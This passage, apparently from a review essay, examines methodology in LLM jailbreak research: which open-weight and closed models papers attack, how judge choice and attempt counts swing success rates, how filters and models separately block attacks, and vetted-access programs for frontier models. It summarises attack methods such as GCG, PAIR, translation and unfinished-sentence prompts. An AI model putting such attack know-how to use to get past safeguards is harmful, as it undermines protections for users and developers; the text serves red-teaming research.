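| Year | Paper | Open-weight targets include | Closed targets include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wei and colleagues | None | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 |
| 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Llama 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 |
| 2023 | Yong and colleagues | None | GPT-4 |
| 2023 | The PAIR paper | Vicuna, Llama 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro |
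| 2024 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 |
| 2025 | *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* | Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| 2025 | *Graph of Attacks* | Vicuna, Llama 2 | GPT-4, Claude 3 |
| 2025 | *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks* | Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 to 3, Qwen-Max |
| 2025 | *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* | Vicuna, Mistral | GPT-4, Claude 2 |
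| 2025 | *Imperceptible Jailbreaking* | Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | None in its main tests |
| 2026 | Mohammedalamen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Tiny Aya | None |
| 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen3 | None |
| 2026 | Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Baichuan2, Gemma 2, GLM-4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-4.1 mini |

Llama 2 or Vicuna appears in nine of the 13 papers, including six of the eight from 2025 and 2026. Open-weight Qwen models appear only in the three from 2026, which fits the trend in Dunivin's data. Ten of the 13 papers also include a closed model.

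### A new test of old attacks on old models

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight well-known attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the replies in three ways, including keyword matching, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies.

For the third, they had a larger Qwen model follow the written instructions of StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Murphy and colleagues had used for fine-tuned models. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The published formula combines these into

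$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so a reply had to comply and earn at least 7 of the 10 available points.

The choice of judge changed the results drastically. These are average success rates over the three models:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen judge with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
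| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Request sent unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into low-resource languages, an attack Yong and colleagues introduced in 2023, ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last under the Qwen judge. Under that judge, it did worse than sending the request in English, even though it had four attempts per request, one for each language. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies that their scoring procedure had selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as jailbreaks because they contain no refusal phrase.

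This doesn't refute the original result, because Yong and colleagues attacked GPT-4, which knew enough Zulu to answer, and they counted translated or confused replies separately. Wei and colleagues' encoded requests had also depended on the target's ability. An attack that relies on a skill the target barely has can't be tested fairly on that target. On a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, the translation attack looks nearly perfect with one judge and useless with another, and neither figure is much evidence of how a more capable model would respond.

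The re-test has its own limits, most of which Nguyen and colleagues point out. They ran the full experiment once, used only small models, and didn't check their Qwen judge against human labels. They also used the same Qwen model to help carry out two of the attacks. They make no claims about deployed systems.

Findings by Ran and colleagues cast doubt on many older jailbreak figures for Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. Keyword matching was the second most common way of judging jailbreaks in the papers they reviewed, accounting for 23.1% of uses. They also tested the keyword list from the GCG paper on replies that people had labeled. On one of their two datasets, it caught 99% of the harmful replies, but 42% of the replies it flagged were harmless.

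### Gradients, cost and the risk of suspension

Gradient attacks require access to a model's weights. This explains why Zou and colleagues chose Vicuna and Llama 2 in 2023, but not why much of the later research also targeted open-weight models.

Tan and colleagues used a black-box attack that doesn't even use token probabilities, yet five of their eight targets were open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker model rewrites a prompt, and a separate model called Jev scores the target's reply for qualities such as relevance and completeness. The program uses the scores to decide what to try next.

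The price of API calls doesn't explain this choice well either. The main comparison used the first ten calls for each of 100 requests, or 1,000 calls, which would cost $12 for each attack on each model at the yardstick price of 1.2 cents per call. Tan and colleagues took those ten calls from longer runs, so they made more calls than that, but a university could probably still afford to test several more closed models. Cost may have influenced which closed models the team picked, because all three are small versions that their developers sell cheaply.

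Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times to test whether a model that refuses once will keep refusing. The risk of suspension is a plausible reason to use a downloaded model here, because every API call would be an undisguised harmful request. Cost matters more when researchers need many repetitions, but these 5,000 replies would still be affordable, at about $60 from an API.

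The risk doesn't seem to have kept many researchers from testing closed models, since ten of the 13 papers in the table did so. It may have limited how many requests they sent or which attacks they tried, but a list of targets can't show that.

Access helps explain why researchers use open-weight models, but not why they keep using models from 2023, such as Llama 2. Anyone who can download Llama 2-7B can also download Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, run it on similar hardware and compute its gradients, and no company can close their account for it.

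### Comparison with earlier papers

Researchers who invent an attack have to show that it beats existing ones, and the easiest way is to test it on the same models. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* gives this reason for its choice of targets. For its tests on AdvBench, it followed the settings of two earlier papers, one of them the GCG paper, and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2-13B. Its version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared. The paper also tested newer models, including Claude 3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only on a second set of requests.

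Four of those five old targets are closed models, so researchers keep using outdated models even when they have to pay for them and can't inspect their internals. This suggests that habit and the need for comparable results influence the choice of target independently of access.

Shared testing tools reinforced the choice. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) offered 100 harmful requests, a standard judge, a public collection of successful prompts and a leaderboard. Its four built-in models were Vicuna-13B, Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers could submit results for any model, but the instructions suggested including Vicuna and Llama 2 "for direct comparison with previous attacks". Several of the benchmark's authors had previously written the PAIR paper or the work on random search, so models they had already attacked became part of the standard for other researchers.

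Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) released EasyJailbreak, software that lets a researcher run a published attack in a few lines of code. The worked example in their paper uses PAIR to attack Vicuna-13B. They tested ten models, eight of them open-weight, including two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2 and an early Qwen model. A student using this software can reproduce older results quickly, but has to do extra work to choose a different target.

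Vicuna and Llama 2 are also worth keeping as a pair because one is an easy target and the other a hard one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 11 attacks succeeded on average 77% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 31% on Llama 2-7B, close to the 33% for GPT-4. Testing on both is a cheap way to find out whether an attack works only on Vicuna, in which case its success doesn't show much.

Results on the same target are less comparable than they look, because the target is only one of the things that have to match. Seven measurements of GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 3% to 64%. Earlier sections gave figures of 34.5%, 56% and 64%, and Zhou and colleagues measured 46%. Nguyen and colleagues got 34% by keyword matching and 18% with their Qwen judge. The lowest figure, 3%, comes from JailbreakBench, and Chao and colleagues attribute it mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

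The number of attempts has a similar effect. If an attack has a probability $p$ of success on each independent attempt, its probability of succeeding at least once in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then at least one of 90 attempts, the most that PAIR allows per request, would succeed about 60% of the time. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that embeds it in a science-fiction story. When they limited both attacks to five replies per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack had a rate of 66%. The limit also reduced the number of starting points for the rewriting attack, so the number of replies may not explain the whole difference.

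A researcher who uses Llama 2 to compare a new attack with a figure from 2023 needs the same requests, judge, settings and number of attempts as the earlier study. Otherwise the comparison is still unfair, and the results also have the drawbacks of testing an old model. Rerunning the earlier attack under the new conditions makes the comparison fair, but a researcher can do that on a newer model too.

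### Retired and changing models

Researchers can repeat an old experiment only if the target model is still available. Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can now replicate work on the original GPT-3 models because OpenAI has retired them. Jailbreak researchers have the same problem. *AJF* (2025), which adapts its attack to how well the target understands a disguised request, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because the version of GPT-4 used in earlier papers was no longer accessible.

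A model can also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. Companies have a particular reason to make changes that block jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tried a popular role-play template, it worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna but on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had trained its models to resist it. Vicuna's weights are fixed, so the template should keep working on that version at the same rate.

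JailbreakBench was partly a response to research that depended on what Chao and colleagues call "evolving proprietary APIs". They chose the open-weight Llama-3-70B as their judge over GPT-4, which was expensive and liable to change. The two models agreed with human experts about equally often, 90.7% of the time for Llama and 90.3% for GPT-4. After OpenAI retires GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on October 23, 2026, researchers will be able to run only two of the benchmark's four original targets, Vicuna and Llama 2.

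An experiment on a downloaded model is repeatable only if researchers record which version they used, along with details such as the software and the numerical precision of the weights. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of methodological mistakes in 72 papers on the security of language models, found that 53 didn't identify their models precisely enough.

The retirement of API models is a good reason to use open-weight models, but a weak reason to use old ones. Anyone who saves a copy of Qwen3-8B can keep using it, just as with Vicuna. The advantage of Llama 2 and Vicuna is that they have more published results to repeat, because researchers began using them early.

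Publication rules may also encourage researchers to test downloaded models. Michaelov and colleagues note that ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences on language technology, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Authors who submit there have less reason to fear rejection for testing only downloaded models.

### Researchers in China

OpenAI doesn't offer its API or its research credits in mainland China. Such restrictions could explain why Chinese institutions use more open-weight models, but the evidence is mixed.

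Dunivin found that Chinese papers use more Qwen but not more Llama or Mistral, and takes this as a sign that openness itself wasn't the attraction. If the restrictions had pushed researchers toward open-weight models in general, Chinese papers should use more of all three. The finding is weaker evidence about access, since a researcher who can't use GPT may prefer Qwen to Llama, perhaps because it handles Chinese better or because colleagues already use it. Dunivin says the data can't separate the effects of performance, price, language, access and institutional support.

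Regional limits haven't stopped Chinese groups from attacking American models. Zhou and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *EasyJailbreak*. Fang and colleagues, most of them at institutions in Shanghai and Beijing, tested six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dunivin estimates that about 48% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions still used a closed model in 2026. The restrictions may make such work slower or more expensive, but these papers don't show by how much.

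Qwen may have become a frequent jailbreak target simply because it became very common in research of every kind. A new attack is more relevant if it works on a model that many people use.

### How well small models stand in for deployed ones

The main objection to these targets is that researchers draw conclusions about commercial products from models that resemble them only loosely. *Chasing Shadows* calls this the surrogate fallacy, which means applying findings from particular models to larger ones, or to language models in general, without enough testing. It found at least partial cases in 34 of the 72 papers it reviewed (47.2%), and only five of the 34 discussed the problem. It describes the mistake as especially serious in security research, where an attack's success depends on how a specific model behaves. The review covered security papers of all kinds, so the rate among jailbreak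 papers alone could differ.

Small open-weight models are often easier to break than closed ones. Zhou and colleagues found an average success rate of 66% on eight open-weight models and 45% on two closed ones. Tan and colleagues' attack averaged 84.4% on five open-weight models with the AdvBench requests. On closed models, it succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-4.1 mini, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The open-weight average would therefore have been a fair estimate for GPT-4.1 mini but a very poor one for Claude.

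Tests on open-weight models can also underestimate how vulnerable a commercial product is. In *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine*, GPT-4 was the most vulnerable of four models, with an attack success rate of 87.2%, compared with 71.3% for Mistral 7B and 69.4% for Vicuna. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that a product is always safer than its stand-in.

Testing an open-weight model in place of a commercial one can hide patterns as well as shift the average. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that open-weight models gave unsafe replies to nearly 100% of requests under one attack, which left little room for differences between languages to show. With GPT-4o, one attack produced unsafe replies to 5% of requests in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. A company would have learned little from the open-weight results about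 which languages needed more safety training.

*Jailbreak Foundry* shows how much results can depend on which open-weight model stands in for a closed one. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 of their rebuilt attacks on ten models, with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, 29.5% on the closed GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's large open-weight model. Testing on Qwen3-14B instead of GPT-5.1 would have more than doubled the measured success rate, and testing on GPT-OSS-120B would have cut it by more than two-thirds.

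GPT-OSS is an unreliable substitute for OpenAI's closed models, even though the same company made it, because different attacks succeed on them. Attacks that disguise a request as code, a database query or another formal structure worked 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS. One attack succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-5.1, 100% with Qwen3-14B and none with GPT-OSS. Another attack worked on GPT-OSS 82% of the time, although half of the 30 attacks never did. The attacks kept the settings from their original papers, many of which had targeted GPT models, so their low scores on GPT-OSS may partly reflect a lack of adjustment.

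Parameter count is less of a problem than these comparisons might suggest. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were slightly easier to break than the 7-billion-parameter versions, and HarmBench found that larger models within a family were no more robust than smaller ones. Differences in safety training, general ability and surrounding filters probably matter more than size alone.

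Defenders of open-weight targets can reply that a deployed product is a poor subject for many experiments. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the choice of model should depend on the claim. A closed model is enough for an existence proof, such as showing that somebody can jailbreak GPT-4. To compare attacks reliably, or to learn why one works, researchers need a model that doesn't change between tests and that they can separate from its filters and hidden instructions. They can't be sure that current closed models meet either requirement.

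Nguyen and colleagues used this control to send Llama 2 each request 100 times, unchanged and with the same model settings. They counted a request as successful if any of the 100 replies was harmful. The success rate was 50% when Qwen judged the replies, 100% with keyword matching, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers. On a commercial service, a filter might have started blocking the requests halfway through. The experiment shows that one refusal is weak evidence that Llama 2 will always refuse, but it doesn't show how often a current product would produce harmful replies. Others can apply the method elsewhere.

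The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The surrogate fallacy is an error in what a researcher concludes, so someone who attacks Vicuna and makes claims only about Vicuna hasn't committed it. The resulting paper may still be of little use to anyone responsible for a deployed system. For attacks that only send prompts, Tan and colleagues' mix of open-weight and closed targets is a reasonable compromise. They could repeat the open-weight tests exactly and use the closed targets to check whether the result held on products in use.

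Control is also not a reason to prefer models from 2023, because researchers can keep Qwen3 or GPT-OSS fixed and inspect their activations just as they can with Llama 2. They lose the direct comparison with older papers, but this may matter little because GCG results vary so widely on a single model.

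## Frontier models open only to selected testers

Unlike Qwen3, OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models are available to researchers only on the companies' terms. Ordinary customers use them through layers of filters. Both companies now give some outsiders greater access, either before a model's release or with relaxed filters.

### Early access and the Safety Fellowship

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that applicants evaluate dangerous capabilities or build controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could do serious harm without further safeguards. A demonstration might have included a jailbreak. But OpenAI wanted scenarios that widely used models couldn't already produce, so a broad comparison of known attacks, such as HarmBench, would have been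 a poor fit. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. OpenAI didn't say how many people it would admit, and its invitation doesn't name anyone it chose. OpenAI said the program would supplement its formal testing, which already involved the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers more money and time but less access. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and pays outside researchers a monthly stipend while they produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its priority areas include robustness and severe misuse, so a jailbreak project could qualify. OpenAI (2026) promised fellows computing support, API credits and mentors from its staff, but no access to internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) described the program as directing outside researchers toward safety questions "at arm's length from the company".

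A fellow may therefore have much the same access to a model as an academic with a standard research grant. The main difference is that a fellow whose attack fails can ask a mentor at OpenAI why, although the company doesn't say how much mentors may reveal. OpenAI put research ability ahead of credentials, so academics could apply, but the announcement came before the selection, so it doesn't show whether any were accepted.

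### Two versions of the same model

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its own risk scale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users could have Astra review code for flaws, but the public version blocked them from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

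Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive filters in those areas, and Anthropic offers it directly only to people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic first split a model this way in June, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

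OpenAI now controls access through a program called Daybreak, which has two levels, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three. Neither company requires applicants to work in industry at the lowest level:

| Program | Who can apply or take part | What it adds to an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI early access, closed January 2025 | Safety and security researchers | Models before their release |
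| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Stipend, mentors, computing support and API credits |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals of cyber requests on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialized cyber models |
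| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Fewer blocks on defensive security work, including with Mythos |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Organizations | Fewer blocks on authorized offensive testing |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Invited researchers | Fewer blocks on biology |

Universities have a clearer route into Anthropic's program. *Cyber Verification Program* lists them among the organizations that may apply. Independent researchers can also apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for that level within two days. Red Team Access is harder for academic groups to get. Anthropic asks for evidence, such as professional certifications, that suits testing firms, government teams and companies' in-house teams, and it has no separate category for university laboratories. It reviews every application for Specialized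 Access with the US government.

OpenAI doesn't mention universities in its rules for Daybreak. Individuals can apply for Blue, but normally not for Red. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released in November 2026. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorized.

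In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding what it then called Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) described the first participating organizations as ranging from open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers to large companies. Some participants may work at universities. But vulnerability researchers use a model to find flaws in other software, so their admission doesn't show that either company has let in academics who want to break the model's own refusals.

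The rules make such admission unlikely. Daybreak members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic's program covers defensive work and authorized offensive testing, relaxes only the cyber filters, and leaves the usage policy in force. The program prohibits requests with stated malicious intent at every level, which would rule out many of the standard test requests in jailbreak research. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that organizations whose main business isn't defense may be ineligible.

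### Which part stopped the attack

An ordinary customer's request passes through safeguards as well as the model. For Fable 5.1, a small program called a probe first reads the model's internal activations and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its assessment and the probe's result together determine whether they are blocked. Each layer can stop an attack, and an account with too many violations can lose access altogether, as the safe harbor campaigners complained.

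Suppose a share $f$ of an attacker's prompts gets past the filters, and the model gives harmful answers to a share $m$ of those. If blocked prompts get no answer, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = f \times m.$$

An outsider who finds that 2% of attacks succeed can't tell whether the model itself resists the other 98% or would answer them all if a separate filter didn't block them. The two systems need different repairs. In the second, anyone who bypassed the filter could get the model to answer anything.

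Fable 5.1 complicates the calculation, because on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that the cyber filters flag. If Opus 4.8 gives harmful answers to a share $b$ of them, the rate becomes

$$\text{ASR} = f m + (1-f)\,b.$$

With made-up values of 5% for $f$, 40% for $m$ and 20% for $b$, the attack would succeed 21% of the time, and Opus 4.8 would account for 19 of those 21 points. A paper that reported 21% as Fable 5.1's success rate would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, its predecessor. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested hacking ability. The filters fired across all the evaluations, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for it.

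Researchers can reduce the confusion by recording which model answered. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide for biology researchers, describes the switch to another model as disclosed and recommends logging model names, times and every switch. Unlike a plain refusal, a logged switch shows that a filter intervened, but it doesn't show how the newer model would have answered.

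### A study of unfinished sentences

Kim, Park and Choi (2026) ran into these limits when they moved from downloaded models to commercial ones for *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly at KAIST, a South Korean university, and studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence. A model tends to finish the sentence before it refuses, and may reveal something harmful in doing so.

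On the open-weight models, the team compared complete requests with unfinished ones, using 210 questions and nine kinds of unfinished ending. The overall success rate rose from 26.4% to 38.4% when any harmfulness score above zero counted as success, and from 13.8% to 25.0% with a stricter threshold of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Chat models use a template, a set of hidden markers showing where the user's message begins and ends, which API customers usually can't change. The effect of unfinished requests depended on whether this template was present. Without it, they raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.9% to 57.9%, but with it, the rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. On Qwen3-4B, the increase was larger with the template, from 42.4% to 65.5%. Anyone who downloads Llama can leave the template out, so the 57.9% figure is a fair measure of that model's risk but a poor guide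 to the risk of a product that always adds the template.

Kim and colleagues also ran experiments that required access to the weights of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They looked for neurons, individual units of the network, that were linked to ending or continuing a sentence. Doubling the activity of the sentence-ending neurons made the models refuse sooner, while quadrupling it produced unrelated text.

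The team tested commercial models much less thoroughly, scoring GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 1,890 prompts, which would cost about $23 per model at the yardstick price. Average harmfulness was between 0.05 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the ending, and between 0.02 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. The judge model's instructions define scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content, and the commercial results include no comparison with complete requests. These results therefore only weakly support the paper's suggestion that closed models share the problem.

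Kim and colleagues wanted to include Claude and other GPT models, but report that "safety constraints imposed by the APIs led to early termination in many cases". They don't identify what ended the replies, which is a crucial gap because the study's main question is when a model stops. If Claude itself broke off in mid-sentence, it would be a counterexample to the pattern in the open-weight models, but if a filter cut the reply short, the test doesn't show how Claude would have finished.

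More credits wouldn't have solved this. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At twice the yardstick price, the same 1,890 prompts would cost about $45, plus any charge for reasoning tokens. A university can afford to send them to one of OpenAI's most capable models but may be unable to interpret the replies.

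### What selected testers get

A tester with relaxed filters could learn more from the same prompts. Daybreak members can turn the reduced refusals on or off for each request, so they could in principle send a prompt both ways and compare the replies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as offering GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The comparison would be possible only for cyber requests, and it would be imperfect because OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Red members.

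Outside evaluators appointed by a developer can get more access. Anthropic gives some of them versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. An evaluator with both versions can measure the training's effect before adding any filters. Anthropic ran its own cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated Mythos 5.1 on terms that show both the advantages and the limits of being a selected tester. Anthropic gave METR API access for ten business days and let it see the model's reasoning. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview a member of its staff. METR was studying whether the model could automate AI research, not whether anyone could jailbreak it. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

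To become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, METR relied partly on another source of information, which it said it was "not able to disclose at this time". Readers know the source exists because Anthropic printed METR's note in the system card, but they can't judge how much weight to give it. METR also said its work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

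An academic with an ordinary account can usually describe everything they saw, and other customers can try the same prompts while the model remains available. But the academic can't get a version without harmlessness training or interview the developer's staff when a result makes no sense. OpenAI's fellows get nearly five months and a mentor, but no internal access.

### Secrecy and independent checks

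Developers justify the restrictions by pointing to what these models can do with their safeguards off. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a vulnerable version of Chrome's engine for running web programs, along with the patch that fixed it, and the model built a complete working exploit in 222 of 410 runs. In a similar internal OpenAI test of recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies ran the tests themselves, but if the results are even roughly right, an unfiltered version would be useful to criminals.

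Developers also cite timing as a reason to limit access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that protect important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this gave them time to repair flaws before attackers got similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* makes a similar case, saying the company wants trusted defenders to have its models before attackers use AI at scale.

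This is a good reason not to give every academic an unfiltered model, but a weaker reason to withhold information about the filtered one, which anybody can already attack. For example, a developer could report whether each blocked request was stopped by the model or by a filter. These reports would have helped Kim and colleagues, but attackers could also use them as a score to guide a search for jailbreaks, much as they once used token probabilities. The developer could avoid most of this risk by giving the reports only to registered researchers, or only after an experiment has ended.

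Researchers object to relying on chosen testers mainly because nobody else can check the results. Anthropic says its evidence suggests that jailbreaking the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". An outsider's failed attacks couldn't confirm this, or show how much of the protection comes from the model. Other vetted teams could repeat some tests on Mythos, but only if Anthropic admitted them and agreed to the work. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues' 2024 warning about hand-picked partners applies here too.

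Large programs such as Daybreak weaken this objection for cybersecurity, because many people outside OpenAI can now see how a less restricted model behaves, but they do little for jailbreak research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 says that in early tests the two new models resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then adjusted the limits on what they refuse. An academic who attacks GPT-6.2 today is testing the adjusted product and cannot repeat the earlier comparison or find out whether the underlying model became harder to jailbreak.
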